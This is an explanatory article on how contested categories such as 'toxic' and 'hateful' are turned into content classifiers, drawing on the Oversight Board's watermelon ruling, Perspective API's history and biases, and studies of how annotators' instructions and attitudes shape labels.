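# How contested labels such as "inauthentic", "extremist" and "harmful" are built into classifiers, and how customers change them

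## What makes a category contested, and how does it become a classifier?

A content classifier is a program that sorts posts, comments, images or accounts into categories, usually by giving each item a score. Social media platforms use classifiers to find material that may break their rules, and publishers use them to screen reader comments. Companies that build language models use them to filter training text and to grade what the models write. Most people can agree whether a picture contains a face or a message is in Portuguese, but people who know all the same facts about a post can still disagree about whether to call it "toxic", "hateful", "extremist", "inauthentic" or "harmful".

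In September 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, ruled on a Facebook picture of sliced watermelon, a fruit with the colours of the Palestinian flag. The slices formed the words "From the River to the Sea", according to The Irish Times in *Meta’s Oversight Board says ‘from the river to the sea’ posts* (2024). The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. Users had reported the picture, and Meta had left it up. Most of the Board agreed with Meta. They noted that people use the phrase with different intentions, and they found signs of solidarity with Palestinians, no call for violence or exclusion, and no mention of Hamas, which Meta lists as a dangerous organisation. A minority cited the phrase's place in Hamas's 2017 charter and argued that, after the attacks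 of October 7, Meta should presume that a post using it glorifies a listed organisation, according to the text the Press Council of South Africa reprinted in *Oversight Board finds Facebook ‘From the River to the Sea’ cases* (2024).

Both sides knew about the charter and both could see the watermelon. They disagreed about how much each should count.

### Contested words and vague words

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) called a concept essentially contested when its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what that use is, and he insisted that people can sustain such disputes with respectable arguments and evidence. *Essentially Contested Concepts* begins with two remarks about a painting. Someone who disputes "This picture is painted in oils" may think the paint is tempera, but both parties agree on what oil paint is. Someone who disputes "This picture is a work of art"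 may be using "work of art" in a different way.

His main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays best. The teams are all playing the same game, since every bowler needs some of each quality, but no general principle ranks speed above direction.

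From this Gallie drew seven conditions. The word must express a value judgment. The thing it values must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and it must be able to change in ways no one can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and have some grasp of their criteria. All parties must trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to develop what the exemplar achieved. These last two conditions distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which one word covers two ideas.

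Vagueness is different from contestedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of "tall": a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no investigation would settle it. A man of 2.1 metres is clearly tall. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes vague words from contested ones by where people disagree. People who argue over a blue-green cloth still agree about plain blue and plain green, but people who argue over democracy disagree about the central cases too. Some consider the United States a model democracy, while others point to its low turnout and to how little power its poorest citizens have. A word can be both vague and contested, and Gallie thought contested concepts were always vague, since one proper use gives no sure guide to the next.

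The difference matters to anyone writing a rule. A clothing shop can define "tall" as 1.85 metres or more and hardly anyone will mind, but a platform takes a side whether it decides that the slogan praises Hamas or that it doesn't.

"Hateful" and "extremist" probably do not meet all seven of Gallie's conditions. His own examples, such as art, democracy and social justice, are terms of praise, and it is hard to name an exemplar of extremism whose authority everyone accepts. Waldron complains that law reviews have applied the phrase "essentially contested" to harm, discrimination, pornography and dozens of other things, often meaning only that people argue about them a lot. A weaker definition is enough for classifiers, in which a contested category is a label whose proper meaning informed people dispute because they hold different values. The watermelon picture fits this definition, although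 the Board's members disagreed partly about the burden of proof, and a presumption against the slogan is also a decision about which mistakes to tolerate.

### Five points at which people fix the meaning

Political scientists faced this problem long before software engineers, when they tried to measure democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided the work into four levels. The first is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. A researcher uses it to form a systematised concept, usually an explicit definition. The last two levels are indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and the scores. "Triangle" has only one systematised concept to offer, but "democracy", for which they cite Gallie, has many, so somebody has to choose. Adcock and Collier warn against treating every definition as acceptable, since scholars in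 a field recognise only a certain range of meanings at any time. They also advise researchers to defend their choice by its purpose, and to stop claiming that the word's meaning rules out the alternatives.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science, where they saw people confusing ideas with the measures of those ideas. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police arrest some people who have committed no new crime and miss some who have, so the scores concern the risk of arrest, which differs from the risk of reoffending. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critique of Google's toxicity classifier, call the explicit definition of an idea the construct,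 while Jacobs and Wallach use that word more broadly, for the abstract idea itself. Operationalisation is the step from the definition to something that people or machines can label, score or count.

In a classifier, this work happens at five points: the definition, the guideline, the annotators' labels, the trained model, and the threshold, together with the action it triggers.

A platform's policy staff usually write its definitions, while researchers write those for academic datasets. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, cites five things that a definition of hate can specify: the target groups, their social status, the perpetrator, the type of negative reference, and the type of consequence. People can also disagree about which category applies. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea* (2024)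 reports that the users who appealed over the watermelon picture and two similar posts argued that the phrase broke Meta's policies on hate speech, violence and incitement, or dangerous organisations. Attacking a people, calling for violence and praising a listed group are separate violations, and each needs its own definition.

The guideline turns the definition into instructions for annotators, the people (or sometimes models) who assign labels to examples. Whoever commissions the labels normally writes the guideline. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring the behaviour of AI systems, recommends that guidelines define each pattern to look for, with examples and counterexamples. One line can decide the label for the watermelon picture. "Treat the slogan as glorification unless the post shows otherwise" leads to one label, and the opposite default leads to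 the other. The guideline's writer must also decide whether annotators should apply the rule even if they disagree with it (prescriptive labelling) or give their own judgement (descriptive labelling).

Then someone, often a manager at the platform or a labelling firm, chooses the annotators. For labelling text that demeans a social group, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the group, and crowdworkers, who probably cost least but may need more training. The choice can change the labels. Bhandari cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. The same manager, or an engineer, decides how to combine the answers. If three annotators in ten call the watermelon picture a violation, a majority vote produces the label "no violation" and loses the disagreement, which storing the fraction,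 0.3, would preserve.

Engineers settle the category's meaning again when they train the model, by choosing which posts it learns from and what it receives as input. If most of the training posts that contained the slogan also praised Hamas, the model will probably give the slogan a high score wherever it appears. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API, like most classifiers of its period, scored short pieces of text in isolation. It gave the same words the same score whoever wrote them and to whom, without some of the context that a human reviewer would rely on. Some newer systems replace the learned rule with a policy prompt, a written policy that a language model reads as it classifies.

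Suppose the model gives the picture a score of 0.62. The service's operator sets the threshold above which the system acts, so the picture would come down with a threshold of 0.6 but stay up with one of 0.7. The operator also chooses the action, and might limit the post's reach, withhold advertising or send it to a human reviewer instead of deleting it. The score means less than it appears to. Hartmann and colleagues note that scores from Perspective API did not correspond to severity, to the prevalence of harm or to the share of annotators who agreed, and that researchers using them often set thresholds study by study without recording why.

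In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. Adcock and Collier expected researchers to revise definitions after seeing scores, and Wallach and colleagues add that researchers also revise them because of cost and feasibility. A team whose annotators cannot agree on "glorifies" may narrow the rule to "names a listed organisation", which is cheaper to label. The watermelon picture does not violate that rule, and the team can reach that decision without debating Palestine.

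### Accuracy and validity

Engineers usually test a classifier on labelled posts that they kept out of training. A false positive is a flagged item that does not violate the rule. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rule, and recall is the share of violating items that are flagged. The table applies these measures to an invented case in which a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 posts containing the slogan. Both columns use the same classifier and the same 120 flags, but the annotators followed the reading of the Board's majority in the first column and the minority's presumption in the second.

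| | Majority's reading | Minority's presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that violate the rule | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged and violating | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged but not violating (false positives) | 40 | 0 |
| Violating but missed | 20 | 180 |
| Precision | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy (share of all posts sorted correctly) | 94% | 82% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy from the first column, although a program that flagged nothing would score 90% there. Someone who shares the minority's view would conclude that everything the system flags is a violation, but that it misses three in five violations. Training a new model on the minority's labels would reverse the figures, but would not show that the minority had read the slogan correctly.

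The labels already contain the category's definition. Hartmann and colleagues write that when test and training labels come from the same annotation scheme, agreement between them shows fidelity to that scheme but does not support the construct behind it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American health care in which this caused harm. Hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, but the models they used predicted future costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not comparably healthy. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

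Construct validity is social scientists' term for how well a measure captures the idea it claims to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and that people establish it by argument from several sorts of evidence. Some are simple, such as whether the scores look plausible or help to predict related facts. Others matter more for contested labels. Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole idea. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, members of a group might object that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Discriminant validity is whether the measure avoids picking up other things. A hate speech classifier that gave high scores to any mention of Palestinians would lack it. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Two classifiers with the same flaw will agree with each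 other, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give false security. Consequential validity covers what happens when people use the scores. For instance, a filter for demeaning text might block members of the targeted group from getting help to write about their own lives.

None of this evidence can settle which side of the Board Meta should follow. Adcock and Collier separate disputes over the background concept from questions of validity. Jacobs and Wallach include those disputes in validity, but ask only that the builder state which understanding of the concept the measure uses. They distinguish debates about how best to measure an agreed understanding from debates over which understanding to use. They see the second kind as debates about values, and want people to hold them openly rather than "couched indirectly in mathematics". Even with good evidence that a post breaks its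 rule as written, a platform must also defend the rule to claim that the post is hateful.

### Those who pay and those who press

People outside the engineering team can also influence these five points, either as customers or as requesters. A customer pays for the classifier, the labels or the platform's service. Examples are a firm that licenses a detection tool, a platform that hires a labelling company and an advertiser that buys space. A requester is a government or group that presses for enforcement without paying for it. The same body can be both. An interior ministry, for example, is a customer when it licenses an extremism classifier from a vendor and a requester when it asks a platform to take down a post.

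Customers who commission labels can change the most. They can write the definition and the guideline, choose who annotates, and send back work they think is wrong. If they also train the model and run the service, they control all five points. The buyer of a finished classifier usually controls only the threshold and the action, as users of the free Perspective API did. An advertiser may never see a classifier, but it can change the action by refusing to have its brand appear beside the watermelon picture, whether or not the picture is hateful. If it spends enough, it can also press the platform to change the definition.

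Requesters mostly influence the first and last steps, which are the definition of the category and the action taken on a post. A legislature can change the definition. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, required platforms to remove clearly illegal content even if their own rules allowed it. Hartmann and colleagues count that law among the pressures that led platforms towards centralised and increasingly automated moderation. An official or a campaign group that wants one post removed can directly affect only what happens to that post, though a threat of fines can give the request more weight than a customer's contract. Companies write the guideline, choose the annotators and train the model internally, where requesters seldom see the process, but requesters can still affect these steps indirectly. If Meta took down the watermelon picture at a government's request and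 later trained a model on its own removal decisions, the picture would enter the training data as an example of a violation.

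## How did Perspective API turn "toxic" into a score?

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it toxic. Publishers have used it since 2017 to sort reader comments, and researchers have used it to measure abuse on social media and to grade language models. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw published more about its classifier than most companies do, so outsiders can trace most of the steps from the definition of "toxic" to the score.

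### How it became a standard

The project grew out of a meeting between a Jigsaw team and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews and Jigsaw's own documents. The team concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, citing a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back a post after seeing someone harassed. Human moderators could not read every comment on a large site, so Jigsaw set out to imitate their judgment with machine learning.

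Publishers adopted Perspective quickly. Coral, a commenting system that includes it, served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, among them The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, Hartmann and colleagues report. It was free, responded in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Google's name and a partnership with The New York Times gave it credibility.

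Researchers liked Perspective for the same reasons. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it: 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 18 were general critiques. After popular benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models) began to rely on its scores, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard this way, before anyone had shown that it measured toxicity well. It beat academic hate speech models in tests on real-world data, but still did poorly in absolute terms.

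### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Jigsaw tried several words for bad comments and settled on "toxic" partly because annotators agreed on it more than on the others. This higher agreement made labelling easier but did not make the label valid.

Under the public definition, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions for annotators, which Rieder and Skop quote, required only one of these conditions. They covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

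*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) includes the test sentence "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact." An annotator might find nothing rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in it, but expect it to drive some girls out of a maths forum. She would have to label it non-toxic under the public definition but toxic under the instructions. Perspective scored it at 0.25, which most users would have treated as non-toxic. That score doesn't show how often the tool missed such remarks, because Piedras and colleagues kept only sentences that scored below 0.5 for this part of their test.

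The "or" also covers rude comments that bother nobody. Piedras and colleagues wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, and Perspective rated every one as toxic. An annotator who followed the instructions literally might also have rated them toxic, although the model may just have learned that swear words usually accompany abuse.

Even Jigsaw's staff described the rule inconsistently. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a paper by Google and Jigsaw employees, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) say they reused an earlier annotation template, but they give the version of the definition that uses "and".

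The second half of the definition is also a claim about behaviour, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site. Toxic posts may hold onlookers' attention while driving away the people they attack, but an annotator has to predict a single effect without being told which reader to consider.

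### From ten opinions to one number

To build the main model, Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to rate comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They had first passed a test on examples with "correct" answers, and they could not see the conversation the comment came from. Jigsaw combined their answers into a single label for each comment, and engineers trained neural networks to predict these labels from the text alone. Talas and Hutchings found that the finished model ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues could not find in the published documentation.

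A second group of models came from a partnership with the New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, going back to 2007, with the tags its moderators had used when rejecting them. One of the resulting scores estimated how likely the Times was to reject a comment. A former Times editor told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had rejected most comments under one broad tag, "inflammatory", and would have used finer ones had they known the tags would train a model. Other news sites later used the rejection score to promote high-quality discussion, and so applied the Times's moderation standards to their own comments. In this case a customer did define a label, and the partnership was public.

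Jigsaw's documentation described the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. That description is hard to take literally, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and hardly any real forum has that mix.

Suppose the scaling worked perfectly, so that of every ten comments scoring 0.7 in the balanced dataset, seven were toxic and three were harmless. On a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so seven toxic comments would get that score for every 57 harmless ones (3 × 19). A comment that scored 0.7 there would have an 11% chance of being toxic, and one that scored 0.9 would have a 32% chance.

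A site could allow for this by testing thresholds on its own comments. Jigsaw offered guidance on thresholds and advised against removing comments without human review. El País used the score to warn people before they posted, and other publishers used it to sort their moderators' queue. Researchers mostly turned the score into a yes or no, with a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7.

### The same text, scored again

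Jigsaw retrained its models regularly. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference this made. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that another team had published in 2020 with each sentence's Perspective score. That team had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and split each one into a prompt, for a language model to continue, and the original ending. The collection works well as a frozen test set, a fixed set of items that people can rescore later to find out what has changed.

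In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective API. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

This is label drift, a change over time in what a label covers, whatever the cause. Some of the changes were clearly improvements. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 under the old model to 0.01 under the new one, and a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new model also gave high scores to several prompts with run-together or misspelled obscenities that the old one had missed. But many of the prompts that became non-toxic contained words such as "black", "white"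 and "sex", and it is harder to tell whether Jigsaw had fixed a mistake in those cases or changed what it counted as toxic.

The 46% probably overstates how much more lenient the service had become on ordinary text. The dataset's creators had deliberately collected sentences that the old model scored highly. Such a collection will contain many of that model's false alarms, which almost any better model would score lower. But scores also changed on text that nobody had picked for its scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that had come out only months earlier. Its main toxicity figure, the average score of the most toxic of 25 outputs per prompt, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%.

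They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. On its main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that Perspective classified as toxic, 13 models got new values and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. HELM had scored each model when it joined the benchmark, so the older entries had scores from an older version of Perspective.

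Slurs and coded language change, so a toxicity classifier needs retraining. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective API, but they complain that users could not tell when it had done so. Jigsaw posted some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all, and it did not let users go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop in UDDIA's scores.

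Nobody has shown that a customer caused any of this drift. Customers could influence the model by sending corrected scores back through the service and sharing labelled comments with Jigsaw. Rieder and Skop describe these as ordinary ways of improving the model, and they probably were. But if a large publisher had used them to make the model more tolerant of its own readers, people outside Jigsaw would have seen lower scores and no explanation, just as Pozzobon and colleagues did.

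### Errors by group and language

Soon after the launch, researchers and activists noticed that words such as "gay" and "black" raised a comment's score. Jigsaw investigated, and in 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at the company reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. These words appeared more often in abusive comments than in harmless ones in the training data, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

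Dixon's team listed 51 identity terms and put each into the same template sentences, some toxic and some not, to see whether the term alone changed the score. They then added Wikipedia article text containing the terms, which they counted as non-toxic, until the terms were no longer overrepresented in toxic examples. The repair worked for the terms on the list. Rieder and Skop ask who chooses the list, since a group missing from it gets no such protection.

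Goyal and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that comments in African-American English were more likely than others to receive high toxicity scores. They also cite work by Gomes and colleagues, who found that Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Errors across languages could go in either direction. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Ghosh and colleagues that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This single word shows that such a gap was possible but is little evidence of how common it was.

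The evidence on German is much broader. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) compared German tweets about Covid vaccines with machine translations of them into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed after the same process, which suggests that the gap did not arise simply because machine translation softened the language. On average, a platform that removed posts above a fixed score would have acted against four times as many German tweets as English versions of the same tweets. A few exact scores also kept recurring, and made up more than a tenth of all results for tweets from German-speaking countries. This looks more like a technical fault than a difference of opinion about rudeness, but the researchers could not find the cause from outside the system.

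The bias against African-American English is even harder to explain. The annotators may have misread the dialect, the instructions may have led them to penalise it, or it may have appeared in the training comments mostly in quarrels. Each cause would need a different remedy. To identify the cause, a researcher would need to know who the annotators were and which text they saw, but Jigsaw did not publish that.

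Jigsaw's own staff later showed that the choice of annotators could have mattered. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. The African American or LGBTQ group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale for about one comment in eight. The differences went both ways and largely cancelled out. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's, and did not differ significantly from the African American group's. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed exactly. Annotators' beliefs may matter too. The experiment used new annotators, so it cannot explain why the deployed model made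 its particular errors.

People disagree about what is toxic, so asking different people would not have produced one correct answer for everybody either. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ people, young adults and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A service that gives every site the same score for a comment has to average over these differences.

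Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw helped people find them. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models and ran a public competition to reduce identity-term bias. Goyal and colleagues also released all 382,500 of their annotations. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism Perspective received does not show it was worse than commercial tools nobody can inspect.

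### When the tool grades its own pupils

Perspective's errors could affect more systems once companies started using it on language models. Google and DeepMind reported using it to filter flagged text out of their training data. Researchers used its scores to label new datasets, and trained other classifiers and "detoxified" language models on those datasets. They then evaluated the results with Perspective, either directly or through benchmarks it had labelled, such as RealToxicityPrompts.

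If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless remark in African-American English as toxic, a company that uses it to filter training data will remove that remark and many others like it, and the language model will learn less about how people use the dialect. If the model produces a similar remark anyway, a test that also uses Perspective will repeat the mistake rather than reveal it, and the model will get a worse score. A rival model that avoids the dialect altogether will score better, and its developers can report that it is less toxic.

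Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. The individual steps are well documented, and Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues on how such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of minority speech. They did not measure how much the errors grow with each cycle, and say that this part of their case rests on qualitative evidence. Breaking the circle requires evaluating the model independently of Perspective, for example by having people label the model's outputs without seeing Perspective's scores.

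### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement. After 31 December, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat Pozzobon and colleagues' experiment or check a score in an old paper.

Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, set out ten requirements for a successor, and asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three competitions that Jigsaw ran, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will stay in use after Perspective shuts down.

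## Do labels record the written rule or the annotators' own values?

The labels used to train Perspective API could have recorded Jigsaw's written definition of "toxic", the annotators' own ideas about rudeness, or a mixture. A platform that wants to change what a classifier flags can get different labels by rewriting the definition if annotators follow it, but may have to hire different annotators if they follow their own values.

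### Opinions and rulings

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should choose in advance between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own judgement, like a detailed opinion survey, and suits researchers who study how views of hate speech differ. Prescriptive labelling requires annotators to follow the guideline and suits engineers who have to enforce a platform's content policy.

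If two annotators disagree while applying a written guideline, one of them has misapplied it or the guideline is unclear, and the team has something to fix. If they disagree while giving their own opinions, the disagreement may be what the researcher hoped to measure. It may also be a mistake, but the team can't check because there is no correct answer. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels are then neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

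One experiment randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
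|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Judging by the figures, annotators in the first group would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance, so 74% agreement is a poor result.

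The short definition did not help. The annotators who had it also tended to disagree with each other about the same posts that divided the people giving personal opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Jigsaw's definition was short too, so Perspective's labels probably depended a good deal on the annotators' own ideas of toxicity, although nobody has run this comparison with Jigsaw's instructions. The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the experiment tested only one set on one small sample of posts.

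### "Is it there?" and "Does it break the rule?"

The wording of the question can change the labels even when the rule is simple. Suppose a forum bans obscene language. Its engineers could ask annotators which comments contain obscene language, train a model on the answers, and remove whatever the model flags. Or they could show annotators the rule and ask which comments break it. Logically, both questions should have the same answers.

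*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people who judged whether an item broke a rule gave different labels from people who only identified the features the rule banned. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or snippets of text, and 20 crowdworkers labelled every item in each of two conditions. People in the first condition never saw the code. They ticked the features they thought were present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if they had ticked any. People in the second condition read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features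 that justified their decision.

People found fewer violations when judging the rule. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The differences were largest for debatable items. Answers to the two questions differed significantly for 38% of all meals and for 63% of the meals that annotators in the first condition had disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments. Comments are the closest of the four to content moderation, so the larger figures may not apply to it.

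Even when the researchers told a further group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", its answers still differed from those of people judging whether the rule was violated. Asking those judging the rule whether an item complied, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could harm someone, whereas a mistaken description is only a factual error. They did not test this.

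The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. The models trained on the feature answers were less accurate and produced more false positives. Using these labels instead of direct judgements reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding between half and 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

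Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature answers "descriptive", but they use the word differently from Röttger and colleagues. They would apply it to all three groups in the hate speech experiment, because even the group with detailed guidelines was deciding whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's policy. They also name Perspective API as a system that uses factual labels to judge whether a rule was broken. Jigsaw's annotators rated how toxic a comment was, not whether a site should remove it, so a site that removes everything above a threshold is treating a toxicity rating as a decision to remove.

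### What annotators' beliefs predict

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines which personal views influence how annotators label toxicity. Its two studies of Americans deliberately gave participants no definition of toxicity. In the first, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African-American English, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard questionnaire that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

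The table gives the main correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a dash means that the researchers found no significant link.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African-American English posts rated racist | Posts with swear words rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
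| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

A correlation of −0.57 is large for a study of attitudes. It means annotators' scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts. The same scores account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings of African-American English. The paper's abstract reports both findings in one sentence, although the first is far stronger.

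The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservative annotators rated posts in African-American English as more racist, especially posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

Race itself predicted much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts in the first study as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. The researchers had expected white annotators to rate African-American English as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no such difference. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence of a difference. Balancing a labelling team by race alone could therefore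 leave most of this variation in place.

Sap and colleagues also compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in what the researchers describe as a pilot, and the comparison cannot show what Jigsaw's own annotators believed.

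Later work has narrowed the claim that groups label differently. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four English datasets with more than 205,000 labels. The analysis accounted for some annotators being stricter than others about everything, and some posts being worse than others. Without that adjustment, a few strict people can make their whole group look strict. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait predicted the ratings by itself. In a third, the researchers split the annotators into two halves, and only how much a person cares about protecting vulnerable people from harm predicted the ratings in both. In the fourth, which Kumar and colleagues had collected, the reliable predictors were whether the annotator wanted the particular post removed and whether they minded seeing it, and both are close to the toxicity rating itself.

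Combinations of annotator traits and post content mattered more than traits alone. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, women seemed to rate posts with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. Sap and colleagues' strongest result also combines annotators' attitudes to race with posts about race. Maurer and colleagues' findings therefore mostly weaken general statements such as "women are stricter". Their method deliberately discards small and uncertain effects, so a trait that dropped out may still have some influence.

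Belonging to the targeted group does not consistently make annotators stricter or more lenient. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) compared how people labelled hate against their own group with how others labelled it, and found significant differences for 16 of 29 social attributes. Insiders saw more hate in ten of these cases and less in six.

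The effect of annotators' politics can also change direction. Conservatives in Sap and colleagues' studies were less likely to see racism in anti-Black posts, but in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans used the label "hate speech" more often than other annotators. The link with ideology was modest, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies used different posts, and people may notice hatred most readily when it is aimed at their own side.

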